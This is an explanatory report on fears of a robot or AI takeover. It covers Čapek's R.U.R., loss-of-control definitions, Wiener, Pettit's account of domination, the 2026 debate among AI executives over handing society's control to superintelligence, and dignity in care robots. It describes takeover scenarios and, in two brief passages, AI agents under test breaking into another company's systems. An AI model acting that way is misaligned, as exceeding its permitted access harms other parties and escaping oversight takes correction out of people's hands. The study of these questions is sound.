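# Fears of robots taking over: loss of control, mistreatment of humans and human obsolescence

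## What do people fear when they fear that robots will take over?

For a century, plays, films and newspaper stories have expressed the fear that robots will take over from human beings, and pollsters, engineers and lawmakers now address it too. People mean different things by it. Some fear machines that nobody can switch off. Others fear machines that hurt or humiliate people, or a world that runs perfectly well and has no use for them. Writers often describe each of these as a threat to "human dignity", a phrase that also has more than one meaning.

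### The play that gave robots their name

The word "robot" comes from a 1920 Czech play by Karel Čapek, published in English as *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923). The title names a company that makes artificial workers on an island and ships them by the thousand. Young Rossum, the engineer who designed them, left out every human feature that does not help with work, including the capacity for happiness. One robot replaces two and a half workmen and sells for 150 dollars, including clothes. Harry Domin, the general manager, promises a visitor that within ten years goods will cost practically nothing, poverty will end and people will live only to perfect themselves.

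Ten years later, goods are plentiful, but workmen in America have smashed robots, and people have armed the robots against the workmen. Governments have bought robots as soldiers. A newspaper reports that robot troops have killed more than seven hundred thousand civilians, apparently on their commander's orders, and other news reports say that another week has passed without a recorded birth. Then the robots organise at Le Havre, issue a manifesto that orders the killing of all mankind, seize the ships and telegraphs, and surround the factory. They spare one man, the builder Alquist, because he works with his hands. After their victory, the robots cannot make more of themselves because Domin's wife, Helena, has burned the only instructions.

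In Čapek's *R.U.R.*, all three fears appear well before the robots revolt. Nobody can bring themselves to halt production, because governments want bigger armies, manufacturers want cheap labour, and Dr Gall, the company's physiologist, thinks the public would stone anyone who proposed stopping. Robots carry out the early massacres as obedient soldiers. By then, people have also become idle and childless. The 1923 version only partly explains why births have stopped, with Gall remarking that people are becoming superfluous. In David Wyllie's fuller translation, Alquist says bitterly that women have stopped having children because nobody needs to work or look after anyone any more, and he calls this paradise a curse.

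Čapek himself emphasized the loss of control. According to Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’*, the weapons of the First World War had appalled him, and he told a London paper that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands."

But it matters that the robots who escape are escaping servitude. "Robot" derives from *robota*, which Nyholm (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, translates roughly as "forced labor". Domin admits to wanting an aristocracy of all mankind that lives off "mechanical slaves". Radius, the robot who leads the revolt, first refuses to work, then says that he wants no master, and only then that he wants to be master over people. Kinyon (1999), in *The Phenomenology of Robots*, reads these lines through the philosopher Hegel's account of master and slave, in which the master comes to depend on the slave's work and the slave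 gains the upper hand by doing it. On that reading, Radius wins too completely, because the people he wanted to recognise him as their lord are dead.

The characters never agree on the cause of the disaster. Gall blames himself for secretly making a few hundred robots more irritable and more human, which he did because Helena hoped they would then hate people less. Busman, the business manager, points out that only about one robot in a million was altered, and blames the number of robots that customers demanded. Alquist blames profit and progress. The play only weakly supports the idea that machines will turn on people simply because they have become clever, since its robots had a grievance and people had already taught them to kill.

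### Robots, humanoids, androids and takeover

The robots in Čapek's text are made of a kind of flesh, though many people now imagine them as metal men, and Nyholm describes them that way too. The factory kneads a living paste in troughs, prepares livers and brains in vats and spins nerves by the mile. Helena mistakes a robot typist for a girl and, a few minutes later, mistakes the human managers for robots.

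Researchers today use "robot" for a broader and mostly more ordinary range of machines. Nyholm reports that many of them hesitate to define the word because some common definitions would include smartphones. Those who do define it usually describe a machine with a body that performs some task, using sensors to take in information about its environment and actuators (moving parts such as wheels or grippers) to respond to it. Here, "robot" means a machine with a body that senses its surroundings and acts on them with some independence. This includes self-driving cars and robot vacuum cleaners, which detect furniture and steer around it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, only a tiny fraction of robots have a human shape, and the typical industrial robot follows a fixed script with very little sensing. Such industrial robots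 are at the edge of the definition used here. Chatbots and other programs without bodies are AI systems rather than robots, though some robots run on AI.

A humanoid is a robot with a roughly human shape, such as the small, stylised NAO. An android is a robot designed to pass for a human at a glance, such as Erica, which looks like a woman but isn't modelled on a real person. Some writers call a female android a gynoid, but here "android" covers both sexes. By these definitions, Čapek's robots are closest to androids.

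"Takeover" is harder to define, because people use it for both a violent event and a gradual shift. Here it means a situation in which robots or AI systems, and no longer people, make the important decisions. This can happen by force, as when Radius proclaims the rule of the robots after they have killed the managers. It could also happen gradually, if a society handed over one decision after another, each for a sensible reason, until it could not take them back.

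### The three worries

*Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop robots, individually or as a society. Stahl (2023), in *Dignity*, recounts an everyday case. In 2017, Ibrahim Diallo's access card stopped working at his Los Angeles office because an automated system had dismissed him. The system sent repeated messages revoking his access, and security staff walked him out of the building, though his line manager could find no reason for it. The manager took three weeks to trace the problem to a former employee who had left without approving some action. The system was software rather than a robot, but the problem would be the same with a robot, because the people present could see that something was wrong and couldn't stop it. In the extreme version, machines control the power stations and the weapons, and a whole society is as unable to stop them as Diallo's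 manager was.

*Human mistreatment* means treatment of people by robots, or through robots, that harms, humiliates or disregards them. An everyday example comes from the roboticist Amanda Sharkey, whose imagined scene Stahl quotes. An old woman in sheltered housing has had no human visitor for days. A humanoid brings her a tray, tries some conversation about the weather and urges her to eat up. She does as it suggests, reluctantly, and goes back to stroking a robot seal. No one has struck or insulted her, and if there is a wrong here it is one of disregard. For the extreme, Čapek supplies robot infantry that fire on a crowd in Madrid and leave nine thousand killed and wounded. Those soldiers are putting down a rebellion against the government, which is why the definition has to include harm that people do *through* robots. (People may also mistreat robots, and Helena first comes to the island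 to protest about exactly that. It is a separate subject.)

*Human obsolescence* means that people are no longer needed for work, care, decisions or other roles that gave them standing. The Tesla Bot, which Elon Musk presented in August 2021, was meant to be a humanoid that would work in Tesla's factories so that humans would not have to. The everyday form of this worry is losing one's job to such a machine. At the extreme is Alquist's cursed paradise, or a less lurid possibility that Nyholm draws from the philosopher John Danaher: people who form relations with robots may go out and act in the world less, until they become mere "moral patients", who receive benefits and do little themselves. Unlike the other two worries, this one would remain even if every robot were obedient and kind.

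These worries can be defined separately even though a single event can raise more than one of them. Diallo felt that the guards had led him out like a thief, so his case involves humiliation as well as a failure of control. The old woman's robots may also have made somebody's job unnecessary.

### What "dignity" means

For most of its history, the word "dignity" meant rank. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*, neither the English word nor its Latin and French relatives had an established use meaning the worth of all persons until about 1830 to 1850. In 1948, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights opened with the "inherent dignity" of everyone. The older meanings survived alongside the new one, and three senses of the word are relevant to fears about robots.

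The first is *equal worth*, which every person has to the same degree without having earned it, and which others must respect. In the rest of this report, "human dignity" means this worth. Immanuel Kant gave the best-known statement of the idea in 1785, when he wrote that we must always treat people as ends and never merely as means. A century earlier, the lawyer Samuel Pufendorf gave a plainer version, in which someone who is insulted replies that he is a man and not a dog. Since nobody earns this worth, nobody can forfeit it and a robot could not take it away, but a robot could be the means of violating it. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron explains how both can be true with the example of a person who is legally free but in chains. That person still has the status of a free person, and others are still required to act on it.

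The second sense is *status*, a person's standing in the eyes of others, which rises with a promotion and falls with a public dismissal. Waldron thinks the first sense grew out of this one, as modern societies extended to everybody the high rank that once belonged to nobles. Other scholars dispute this account, but it helps to explain why people shift so easily between saying that everyone has dignity and saying that they have lost theirs.

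The third is a person's *sense of dignity*, the feeling of having worth. A person can lose it when nothing else has changed. Stahl cites psychological research in which people falsely accused of crimes reported a loss of dignity, hope and purpose. The philosopher Suzy Killmister describes a related idea, personal dignity, which depends on standards that people set for themselves and would feel debased to break.

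Diallo's walk to the door shows how equal worth, status and a sense of dignity differ. His equal worth had not changed since the day before. He had lost his status at work, at least for three weeks, and probably his sense of dignity with it for a while.

Of the three worries, mistreatment has the clearest link to equal worth. Leaving an old woman to machines because that is the cheapest way to keep her fed looks like treating her as a thing to be maintained. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on dignity takes a definition from the philosopher William FitzPatrick in which a person's basic worth does not depend on being of use or interest to others. If that is right, obsolescence cannot reduce a person's basic worth, and people who say that robots will rob them of dignity by taking their work must mean their status or their sense of dignity, unless they reject the definition.

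Loss of control is the hardest of the three fears to classify. Sometimes the worry seems to be about humanity's rank among species. The political theorist George Kateb holds that humanity has a "stature" above all other species, and Domin wanted man to be "Lord of creation". A takeover would end that position. At other times the worry seems to be about an individual's standing to object and get an answer, which several philosophers, following Pufendorf, consider central to equal worth.

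Some critics would drop the word "dignity". The bioethicist Ruth Macklin called it a useless concept, and critics test it by deleting it from an argument and checking whether anything is lost. Stahl applies this test to Diallo's case and finds that nothing is, since anyone can see that a firm should not fire a man because its software is opaque. Stahl seems right that we can condemn the firing without the word, but it is less clear that the test captures what was bad about the walk to the door. Stahl does allow that being judged in the eyes of others, and coming to judge oneself through them, is a real moral concern that "dignity" names fairly well.

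### How likely, how bad, and what the fear does now

People who argue about a robot takeover tend to treat three questions as one: how likely a given scenario is, how bad it would be, and how the fear of it now affects the people who have it and what they build, buy or vote for.

Even if a robot uprising is very unlikely, it might still be bad enough to justify some precaution, and the fear of it might still stop a hospital from buying a useful lifting machine. It is also a mistake to judge how likely an uprising is by how strongly people fear it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on AI and robotics gives examples of earlier fears that proved wrong, such as that trains were too fast for souls, and others that proved right, such as that cars would kill children and change the landscape. The entry also says that robots probably cause more public concern than AI systems do, although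 AI systems are likely to affect humanity more.

The third question can be answered even where the first two can't, because press coverage of these fears is already having effects, whether or not any forecast about robots comes true. According to that entry, the coverage has supported research on the ethics of robots and may also undermine it, because journalists tend to treat open moral problems as forecasts about technology.

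A well-founded fear can also change very little. In Čapek's play, the universities petition for limits on robot production and warn that mankind will otherwise die out. Six months before the revolt, Domin notices "signs" of trouble and orders a gunboat, but he keeps the factory running. On the morning when he wrongly believes the revolt is over, he is planning a hundred more factories.

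## What is wrong with losing control to robots, apart from the danger?

People use "loss of control" for several situations, which are not all bad for the same reason. In Čapek's play, Domin could have closed his robot factory on any day before the revolt, so in one sense people kept control almost to the end. But they had lost it in another sense years earlier, because nobody dared to stop production.

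An operator may be unable to stop a machine. In 2018 an experimental self-driving car became the first to kill a pedestrian, and Nyholm (2022) notes in *A new control problem?* that the safety driver on board seems to have had too little control to prevent it. A society may be unable to reverse what its machines do, even if each one has a working switch, because switching them off would also shut down its hospitals and power stations. People may also hand over decisions willingly, for good reasons, and later find that they cannot take them back. This last case is the best test of whether losing control is bad apart from the danger, because no machine has to malfunction and nobody has to get hurt.

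Official definitions of loss of control differ mostly in how permanent the loss has to be. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, covers people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which fits an operator facing a single machine. The International AI Safety Report is stricter. Its 2025 definition required that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control", and its newest wording requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN panel of 40 experts, uses a broader definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), published after AI agents under test had broken into another company's systems. Its definition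 includes any case where people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system, even if they later repair the damage.

The Safety Report concentrates on cases in which AI systems actively undermine human control. It distinguishes these from "passive" loss of control, in which people's control weakens because they rely too heavily on AI for decisions or other important functions of society. A willing handover of control would be passive in this sense. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people can lose control without any machine gaining it. If a fault made every delivery robot in a city stop in the road at once, neither people nor the robots would control the traffic.

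### Wiener's argument from speed

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave the classic account of the danger in "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", published in *Science* in 1960. He argued that understanding a machine is of little use unless one understands it in time. A programmer may eventually be able to work out why a machine took a certain step, but if the machine acts much faster than the programmer can follow, the correction comes after the damage. Wiener compared this to a driver whose car hits the wall before the driver can react to seeing it. He was answering a common reassurance at the time, that a machine can do only what its makers put into it and so must stay under their control.

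The argument depends on the machine acting faster than its supervisor can judge, and on its actions being hard to undo. A stop button helps only if the supervisor knows soon enough to press it. Wiener, whom Nyholm quotes, concluded that if we can't interfere effectively with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure beforehand that we have given it "the purpose which we really desire". He also saw the difficulty that Čapek had dramatized: people want a mechanical slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but the more it has of one quality, the less they can count on the other.

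Wiener's argument concerns danger, so it would give nobody a reason to mind being unable to interfere with a machine whose purpose was exactly right. Control can even make people less safe. Nyholm repeats an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a self-driving car obeys every spoken order. When a passenger on a motorway tells it to stop, it stops where it is, and the cars behind crash into it. If control mattered only as a means to safety, people ought to give it up wherever a machine is safer without it.

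### Control as a good in itself

Nyholm thinks that people value control for more than safety. He first says that control over something involves at least five things: whether it does what one wants, whether one understands it, whether one can monitor it, whether one can intervene and how precisely, and whether one can change or stop it. Control can also be more or less robust. A skilled driver, for example, can keep control of a car in bad weather that would make a poor driver lose it. Different people may have different parts of the control over a robot, and many people could each have a small share while nobody had very much.

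Whether control is good depends on who controls whom, or what. Many philosophers have valued self-control for its own sake. Kant counted it as part of a person's inner worth, but only when accompanied by a good will, and Waldron treats it as an aspect of dignity. Martha Nussbaum includes control over one's environment, meaning political participation, work and property, among the capabilities that make up a dignified life. Audiences admire a gymnast's control of her body even though it has no practical use.

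Nyholm proposes that control over a machine can be a form of self-control. When a hospital or a military unit uses an AI system, the system serves the organisation's goals, and we can regard it as an extension of what the organisation does. Losing control of it is a little like getting drunk and losing control of one's car. The danger to other people is serious, but the driver has also lost control of their own conduct, which is a failing even if the road is empty. This seems to capture something that Wiener's argument leaves out. A hospital that had no idea what its robots were doing on the wards at night would have reason to be ashamed, even if it had gone a year without an accident.

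Nyholm thinks it is bad in itself to try to control an adult who is one's moral equal, and this leads to what he calls a new control problem. When Musk presented the Tesla Bot, he promised a robot weak enough for its owner to overpower and slow enough to run away from. Its faceless design made it easy to see as a tool. If the same company sold something like Erica, the android that looks like a woman, and advertised that buyers would have complete control over it, Nyholm's objection would be that owning one symbolises the control of one person over another. He does not claim that the owner would wrong the android, because he doubts that robots will ever have minds that would make them persons. Yet leaving such a machine uncontrolled might be unsafe. Nyholm calls this a control dilemma, and advises against building humanlike robots without a very strong reason. If they are built anyway, owners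 could at least show that they find this kind of control distasteful.

This part of the argument is weaker. Having considerable control over another human being is often acceptable, as Nyholm grants in the case of parents and children, so a robot can't be objectionable just because it represents such control. A film can also depict slavery without endorsing it. Whether the androids were objectionable would depend largely on how people treated them and what people learned from doing so.

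The idea of extended self-control also leaves out the people a robot controls. Suppose a hospital robot keeps a patient from leaving her bed. If the robot extends the hospital's agency, the hospital is exercising self-control, but the patient is under the hospital's control. If she has a complaint, it is about living under someone else's power, and it would be the same if the robot worked perfectly.

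### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit has developed that complaint into a theory of freedom, first at length in *Republicanism* (1997). Drawing on Roman and early modern writers, he thinks people are unfree when they are subject to a power that can interfere with them at will, whether or not it does. He calls this domination, and thinks it is overlooked by the familiar view that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. A slave with a kindly master may go for years without a blow or even an order, but still needs the master's permission for everything and has good reason to keep the master in a pleasant mood. In later work Pettit uses the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband dotes on her and lets her do most of what she likes, but could stop her if he chose.

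It is also possible to interfere with someone without dominating them. The sailors who keep Ulysses tied to the mast interfere with him, but they are following his orders and carrying out his will. Pettit says that laws, similarly, do not dominate the people who live under them if those people have effective control over the government that makes the laws.

If Pettit is right, there is something wrong with even the most benevolent takeover. Machines that could do as they pleased with people would still be their masters, even if they were wiser and gentler than any human government.

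Some philosophers deny that an unused power takes away anyone's freedom. Matthew Kramer imagines a gentle giant, far stronger and cleverer than his neighbours, who could rule them but wants only to be left alone. Kramer thinks the neighbours are as free as they were before, as long as there is next to no chance that the giant will change his mind. Robots make this objection harder to dismiss. A kindly master troubles us partly because he might stop being kind, and that worry would go if engineers could guarantee a machine's good behaviour. There would still be a difference between being able to do something because one is entitled to and because someone permits it. Pettit thinks this difference matters a great deal, and people who have had to ask a husband or a landlord for permission will probably see why.

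It is less obvious that a machine can dominate anyone. A landslide that blocks the only road out of a village severely restricts the villagers, but it does not dominate them, because it has no will for them to be subject to. Pettit holds that only an agent, such as a person or a company, can dominate, and that a mere system or network cannot. A robot without intentions would therefore seem unable to dominate anyone.

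One reply is that the robot's owners do have intentions. If a company can change what a robot does by sending it new software, the person who lives with the robot is subject to the company's will, and the robot is the company's instrument. This reply applies to most robots on sale today, but not to the extreme scenario in which the owners have also lost control.

For that scenario, defenders of the argument can say that people are in the position of subjects if they must arrange their lives around decisions they can't question or appeal against, whatever makes those decisions. Marx's readers have long made a similar claim about workers, who can't defy the market for long even though it gives no orders to anyone in particular. This reply risks proving too much, because people can't appeal against the weather either. But people choose to build robots and put them in charge of things, so somebody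 owes an explanation for the result, as nobody does for a storm.

Another reply accepts a less demanding definition of agency. Nyholm explains that computer scientists commonly define an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts in pursuit of goals, while philosophers usually require more. A machine that pursued its own goals and could overrule people in doing so would be much more like a master than a landslide, even if it felt nothing. This reply seems the most promising for advanced systems, though it abandons the idea that domination requires anything like a human will.

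### A door that locks itself

Imagine an old man who lives alone with a home robot. One winter night he wandered outside in his pyjamas, and since then the robot has locked the front door at ten o'clock. What is wrong with this, if anything, depends on who can unlock the door.

Suppose first that the man can override the robot. Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, would describe him as "on the loop", because the robot acts by itself unless he tells it otherwise. (With a human "in the loop", the robot would wait for his decision, and with the human "out of the loop", he would have no say.) He only has to say a few words at the door. The arrangement may even give him more control over his life, since the alternative could be a care home, and Formosa rejects the assumption that a robot can gain autonomy only if its user loses it. However, the override has to be secure, because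 if the maker can remove it in a software update, the man's control over his own door depends on the maker.

Now suppose that only the maker can unlock the door. The man has to call a helpline, where a friendly person answers within seconds and has never refused him. His safety has changed very little, but in Pettit's terms his position has changed a great deal, because he now has to ask to be let out of his own house. Formosa's account of paternalism supports the same conclusion, since protecting people without their consent disrespects their autonomy even when it does them good. One remedy that keeps the lock is a contract or law, enforceable by the man, that obliges the maker to open the door on request. This would remove most of the maker's discretion.

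Finally, suppose that nobody can unlock the door before morning, perhaps because the maker has gone bankrupt and its servers are off. This is by far the most dangerous version, because he could not get out in a fire. But it is harder to say who dominates him, since he no longer depends on anyone's goodwill. The maker wronged him by selling a door like this, but that wrong is in the past, and the door still locks every night. He has still lost something important. Formosa recalls the philosopher Joseph Raz's man in a pit, who can choose only whether to eat, sleep or scratch his ear, now or a little later. No one gives that man orders, but he lacks autonomy because he has so few options worth having.

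In Formosa's terms, the old man is out of the loop whether only the maker can open the door or nobody can. Under Wiener's argument the second case is worse, because the danger is greatest when nobody can open the door, while under Pettit's the first is worse because it is the clearest case of domination. A designer who tried to avoid all domination by making a lock that nobody could open would be making a terrible mistake.

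The lock is harder to judge if the man asked for it himself after that winter night. As long as he can cancel the arrangement, he is like Ulysses, who expected the sailors to untie him once the ship had passed the Sirens. If he can't cancel it, he is bound by a decision he made last winter, even if he has since changed his mind. If he has dementia, it may be best for his daughter to hold the override, provided that she has to answer to someone for how she uses it. Even if he said he was content, that would not settle much. Formosa discusses how people adapt their preferences to poor circumstances, and someone who has not gone out at night for two years may well have stopped wanting to.

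### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies argued publicly about a whole society willingly handing over control. Their argument was about superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people, and only incidentally about robots.

The argument began when Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, on discussions inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. People familiar with the discussions said some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Proponents argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people ought to drive much less. Likewise, they argue, once AI is better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, it would be irrational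 or even unethical to refuse it control there. Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February of life-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people then made worse decisions.

Rival executives were already objecting, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

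On the day the Axios report appeared, Amodei wrote that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Axios stood by its report. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. He argued that even if a central authority made decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination, and he rejected any sacrifice of legitimacy "at the altar of efficiency or security." This is close to Pettit's objection to the kindly master.

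The two sides agree on the main point. Altman had called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei used the same phrase about handing governance to AI. Amodei wanted to allow more autonomy for AI that completes particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thought this would save many lives in some cases, but that companies might need to limit autonomy where AI builds the next AI systems, or slow down where it destroys jobs too quickly. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him accusing rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". All of these companies sell systems that automate decisions, and Mills found that some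 AI leaders were privately worried about a public backlash, so their statements are better evidence of what they think they should say than of what they will do.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but it will not always hold. A robot that locks a man in a room is completing a task and also governing him. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. That could be called a task, but the systems would be governing anyone who needed an income. The self-driving car is a reassuring example largely because the passenger chooses the destination and can get out. It may be better to ask whether the people affected by each decision can reverse it.

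People would also have to understand the machines well enough to know when to intervene. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science. People might then keep all their current legal powers but be unable to use them.

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that even if an AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Wiener wanted to be sure of the machine's purpose because people might not be able to interfere,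 whereas Altman and Brockman want people to keep control even when they are sure of the purpose.

Some people in the industry don't expect to have the choice. Elon Musk has said that people will become "like pet Labradors" to a superintelligence, which fits Pettit's account of life under a kindly master. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks that much of the industry silently agrees that machines will replace people as the driving force in society, a view he rejects. *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), in The Harvard Crimson, reports a lecture in which he said that people hold this view because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", and not because they think it good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes meeting an employee of a large AI lab who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule everyone.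 His acceptance hardly seems willing, since he told her "It's not my preferred outcome" and preferred it to what he feared most, which was that everyone might die.

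## How could robots mistreat people?

Robots can mistreat people while still under human control, and most forms of mistreatment don't require a particularly clever machine. The robot troops in Čapek's play were apparently obeying orders, and the humanoid that brought the old woman her tray did what its owners wanted.

### What present machines can already do

The simplest forms of mistreatment are injury and killing, since robots exert physical force on the world, as Müller (2020) notes in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. These can happen without any intent to harm, as when a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Coercion can be simple too, since a lock and a timer would be enough to keep an old man in his house at night. *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 248 publications on robots that keep older people company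 or help them to communicate. Among the questions it found unsettled was whether such a robot may ever act without a person's consent to protect them.

Humiliation depends more on what the treatment means to the person or to whoever is watching. Someone who gets a robot where they expected a carer may conclude that they are no longer worth a person's time. The HRI Value Compass, an online guide to values in human-robot interaction, classes this as degradation, even if the robot works perfectly. A related wrong is treating adults as children. Leineweber and colleagues report a worry that toy-like robots infantilise the people who use them, and Stahl recounts Amanda Sharkey's concern that carers may come to see an old person with a robot pet as childish. Much of the harm would then come later, from the way the carers spoke to the person.

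Deception is common, and some people defend it. The usual example is Paro, a robot seal that reacts to touch and sound much as a pet would. *Demands of Dignity in Robotic Care* (Laitinen, Niemelä and Pirhonen, 2019) describes a study in which nursing-home staff valued Paro because residents with dementia enjoyed looking after it. The staff did not mind whether a resident took it for a robot, a seal or a baby. Critics object that Paro does not return the resident's affection. But looking after Paro also gave residents who spent their days receiving help a chance to be the helper, and Leineweber and colleagues found indications that some deception may make benefits such as reduced stress easier to achieve. Any deception would be by the designer or the nurse, since Paro has no beliefs to misrepresent.

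Objectification, or treating a person as an object, is harder to notice. A nurse using a lifting robot may watch the controls instead of the patient throughout the move from bed to chair. Laitinen and colleagues list objectification as a risk even with a nurse present, though they add that the robot can also free the nurse to attend to how the patient feels. Sex robots raise a less direct worry. According to Stahl, the campaigner Kathleen Richardson fears that they will strengthen a habit of treating women as things that satisfy men's needs. This would put women at risk even if they had never encountered the robots and the robots' users were content.

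These machines don't want anything. A robot would need aims of its own to be cruel for the sake of it, to despise people, or to use them for its own ends, as Čapek's robot Radius intended when he said he wanted to be master. The AI agents that broke into another company's systems during tests in 2026 suggest that software can already do harmful things nobody ordered, but that is still far from despising people.

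### Can a thing that intends nothing show disrespect?

If a stranger steps on your foot, it hurts as much by accident as on purpose, but it is an insult only if they meant it. Disrespect seems to be an attitude, or at least to express one. If so, a robot that has no attitudes could hurt people but not disrespect them, and much of the talk about robots and dignity would be confused.

Laitinen and colleagues answer by distinguishing what agents ought to do from how things ought to be. Only moral agents, beings that can have duties, can break a duty. Clocks and chairs have no duties, but a clock ought to show the time reliably and a chair ought not to collapse under a person's weight. Norms like these create duties for people. Clockmakers ought to make clocks that work, and a shopkeeper who sells an unreliable clock should warn the customer.

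In their account, human dignity sets norms of the same kind for robots. A robot ought to be such that it does not injure people, block their choices or stifle their thinking and feeling. It also ought to help people stay well, make choices, think and feel. Laitinen and colleagues call it a violation of dignity when a person breaks the negative part of such a requirement, and neglect when a person fails to meet the positive part. The humanoid with the tray did not violate anyone's dignity, but a life with only that robot for company would be a clear case of neglect.

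Laitinen and colleagues compare the robot with a falling tree. A tree can crush someone, but it would be odd to accuse it of disregarding the victim's dignity, because there was no way it ought to have behaved. There are ways a robot ought to behave, so it can violate the claims of dignity in a derivative sense, by causing harm that would be a breach of duty if a moral agent had caused it. Laitinen and colleagues place the blame on people, namely manufacturers, sellers, owners, trainers, users, legislators and the voters who chose the legislators.

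This explains how a robot can wrong somebody without being a wrongdoer, and it shows where the victim can complain. It seems less successful as an account of disrespect. A chair that collapses also fails to be as it ought to be, but nobody feels insulted by it. A fault probably becomes an affront because of something about the people behind the machine. A printed letter of condolence with a stamped signature has no intentions, but it may show how little trouble the sender was willing to take. Similarly, a care home disrespects a resident through its robots if it leaves her alone with them because she is unlikely to complain. If everybody involved took proper care and the robot failed anyway, she has been harmed, and her sense of dignity may have suffered, but it is hard to find anyone who disrespected her.

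### Where the carer is

The role of the people around a care robot therefore matters. Laitinen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of care by where the human carer is. In *robot-assisted* care, a carer does the work with a robot's help, such as a lifting machine at the bedside or a delivery robot in the corridor. In *robot-based* care, the robot itself deals with the older person, as a home assistant robot does. *Teleoperated* care falls between the two because a carer acts on the person through the robot from somewhere else.

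Laitinen and colleagues' doubts are mostly about robot-based care. A robot can take care of people by taking their temperature, handing out medicine and perhaps one day bathing and feeding them. But caring *about* them requires empathy, which the researchers think robots will not be capable of for the foreseeable future. They conclude that robot-based care on its own amounts to neglect, unless the person has plenty of company from other people. In robot-assisted care, the danger is mainly distraction. For example, a robot that keeps losing its Wi-Fi connection can draw the nurse's attention away from the patient.

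Teleoperation largely avoids the puzzle about intention, because an operator who bullies a patient through a robot is bullying the patient. But it has other drawbacks. Laitinen and colleagues cite a pilot study in which a nurse used a robot with a stethoscope to check older adults' health from a distance. The patients felt "as if the nurse was present", but the nurses were frustrated that they could not touch the patients. A remote carer may also fail to notice how the flat smells or what state it is in.

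Care robots may replace very little human contact. Laitinen and colleagues point out that without a robot seal, Sharkey's old woman might have only a hurried nurse who looks in with her tray. That is a good reason to think a robot could improve her day, but even if it does, the home may still be neglecting her.

### Having a robot wash you

Washing is the hardest case in elderly care because the best reasons for and against using a robot both come from no other person being in the bathroom.

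Carers who help people shower do a good deal besides washing them. Klein and Schlömer (2017), in *A robotic shower system*, held focus groups with 14 older adults and 9 professional carers about a planned robot with a motorised chair and a soft, flexible shower arm. The carers said they talk to the person, who may have no other conversation that day. They also encourage people to do what they still can, such as washing their own face, and check their skin for early signs of pressure sores. A machine that only washed people would do none of this. It would also remove human touch, which, according to Laitinen and colleagues, may be the most effective way for people with severe dementia to communicate. Someone washed this way might well feel that their body was being treated as an object to be maintained.

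Felber, Pageau and colleagues (2021), in *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use*, argue nearly the opposite, that robots may protect dignity better than carers do when people need help washing, dressing or using the toilet. Most adults do these things alone, partly to keep their dignity. If they come to need help, another person's presence may feel like an intrusion, whereas a robot is closer to a tool, like a long-handled brush. Felber and colleagues would leave meals, hairdressing and medical examinations to people, because company is part of their purpose. They worry that a resident who got every meal from a friendly humanoid might feel isolated and dehumanised.

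Rismani and Moon analysed a poll about robots that help people bathe. A few participants worried about their privacy in relation to the robot, but more wanted privacy from a human carer. This persuasively suggests that a robot would be less embarrassing, though how much privacy it gives depends on its sensors.

Some of the older people in Klein and Schlömer's groups preferred the robot for independence and privacy, while others wanted a person to help them and talk to them. One liked being able to choose between showering now and showering in two hours. When the researchers asked participants to mark the most important values with sticky dots, eleven of the older participants gave nine dots to autonomy and seven to "self-conception", which included the pleasure of mastering the robot and not having equipment that stigmatises its user. They gave only three to safety, although they treated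 it as essential in discussion. The carers gave eight to safety and none to self-conception. The sample is very small, but it suggests that carers may underestimate how much help with showering can affect a person's view of themselves.

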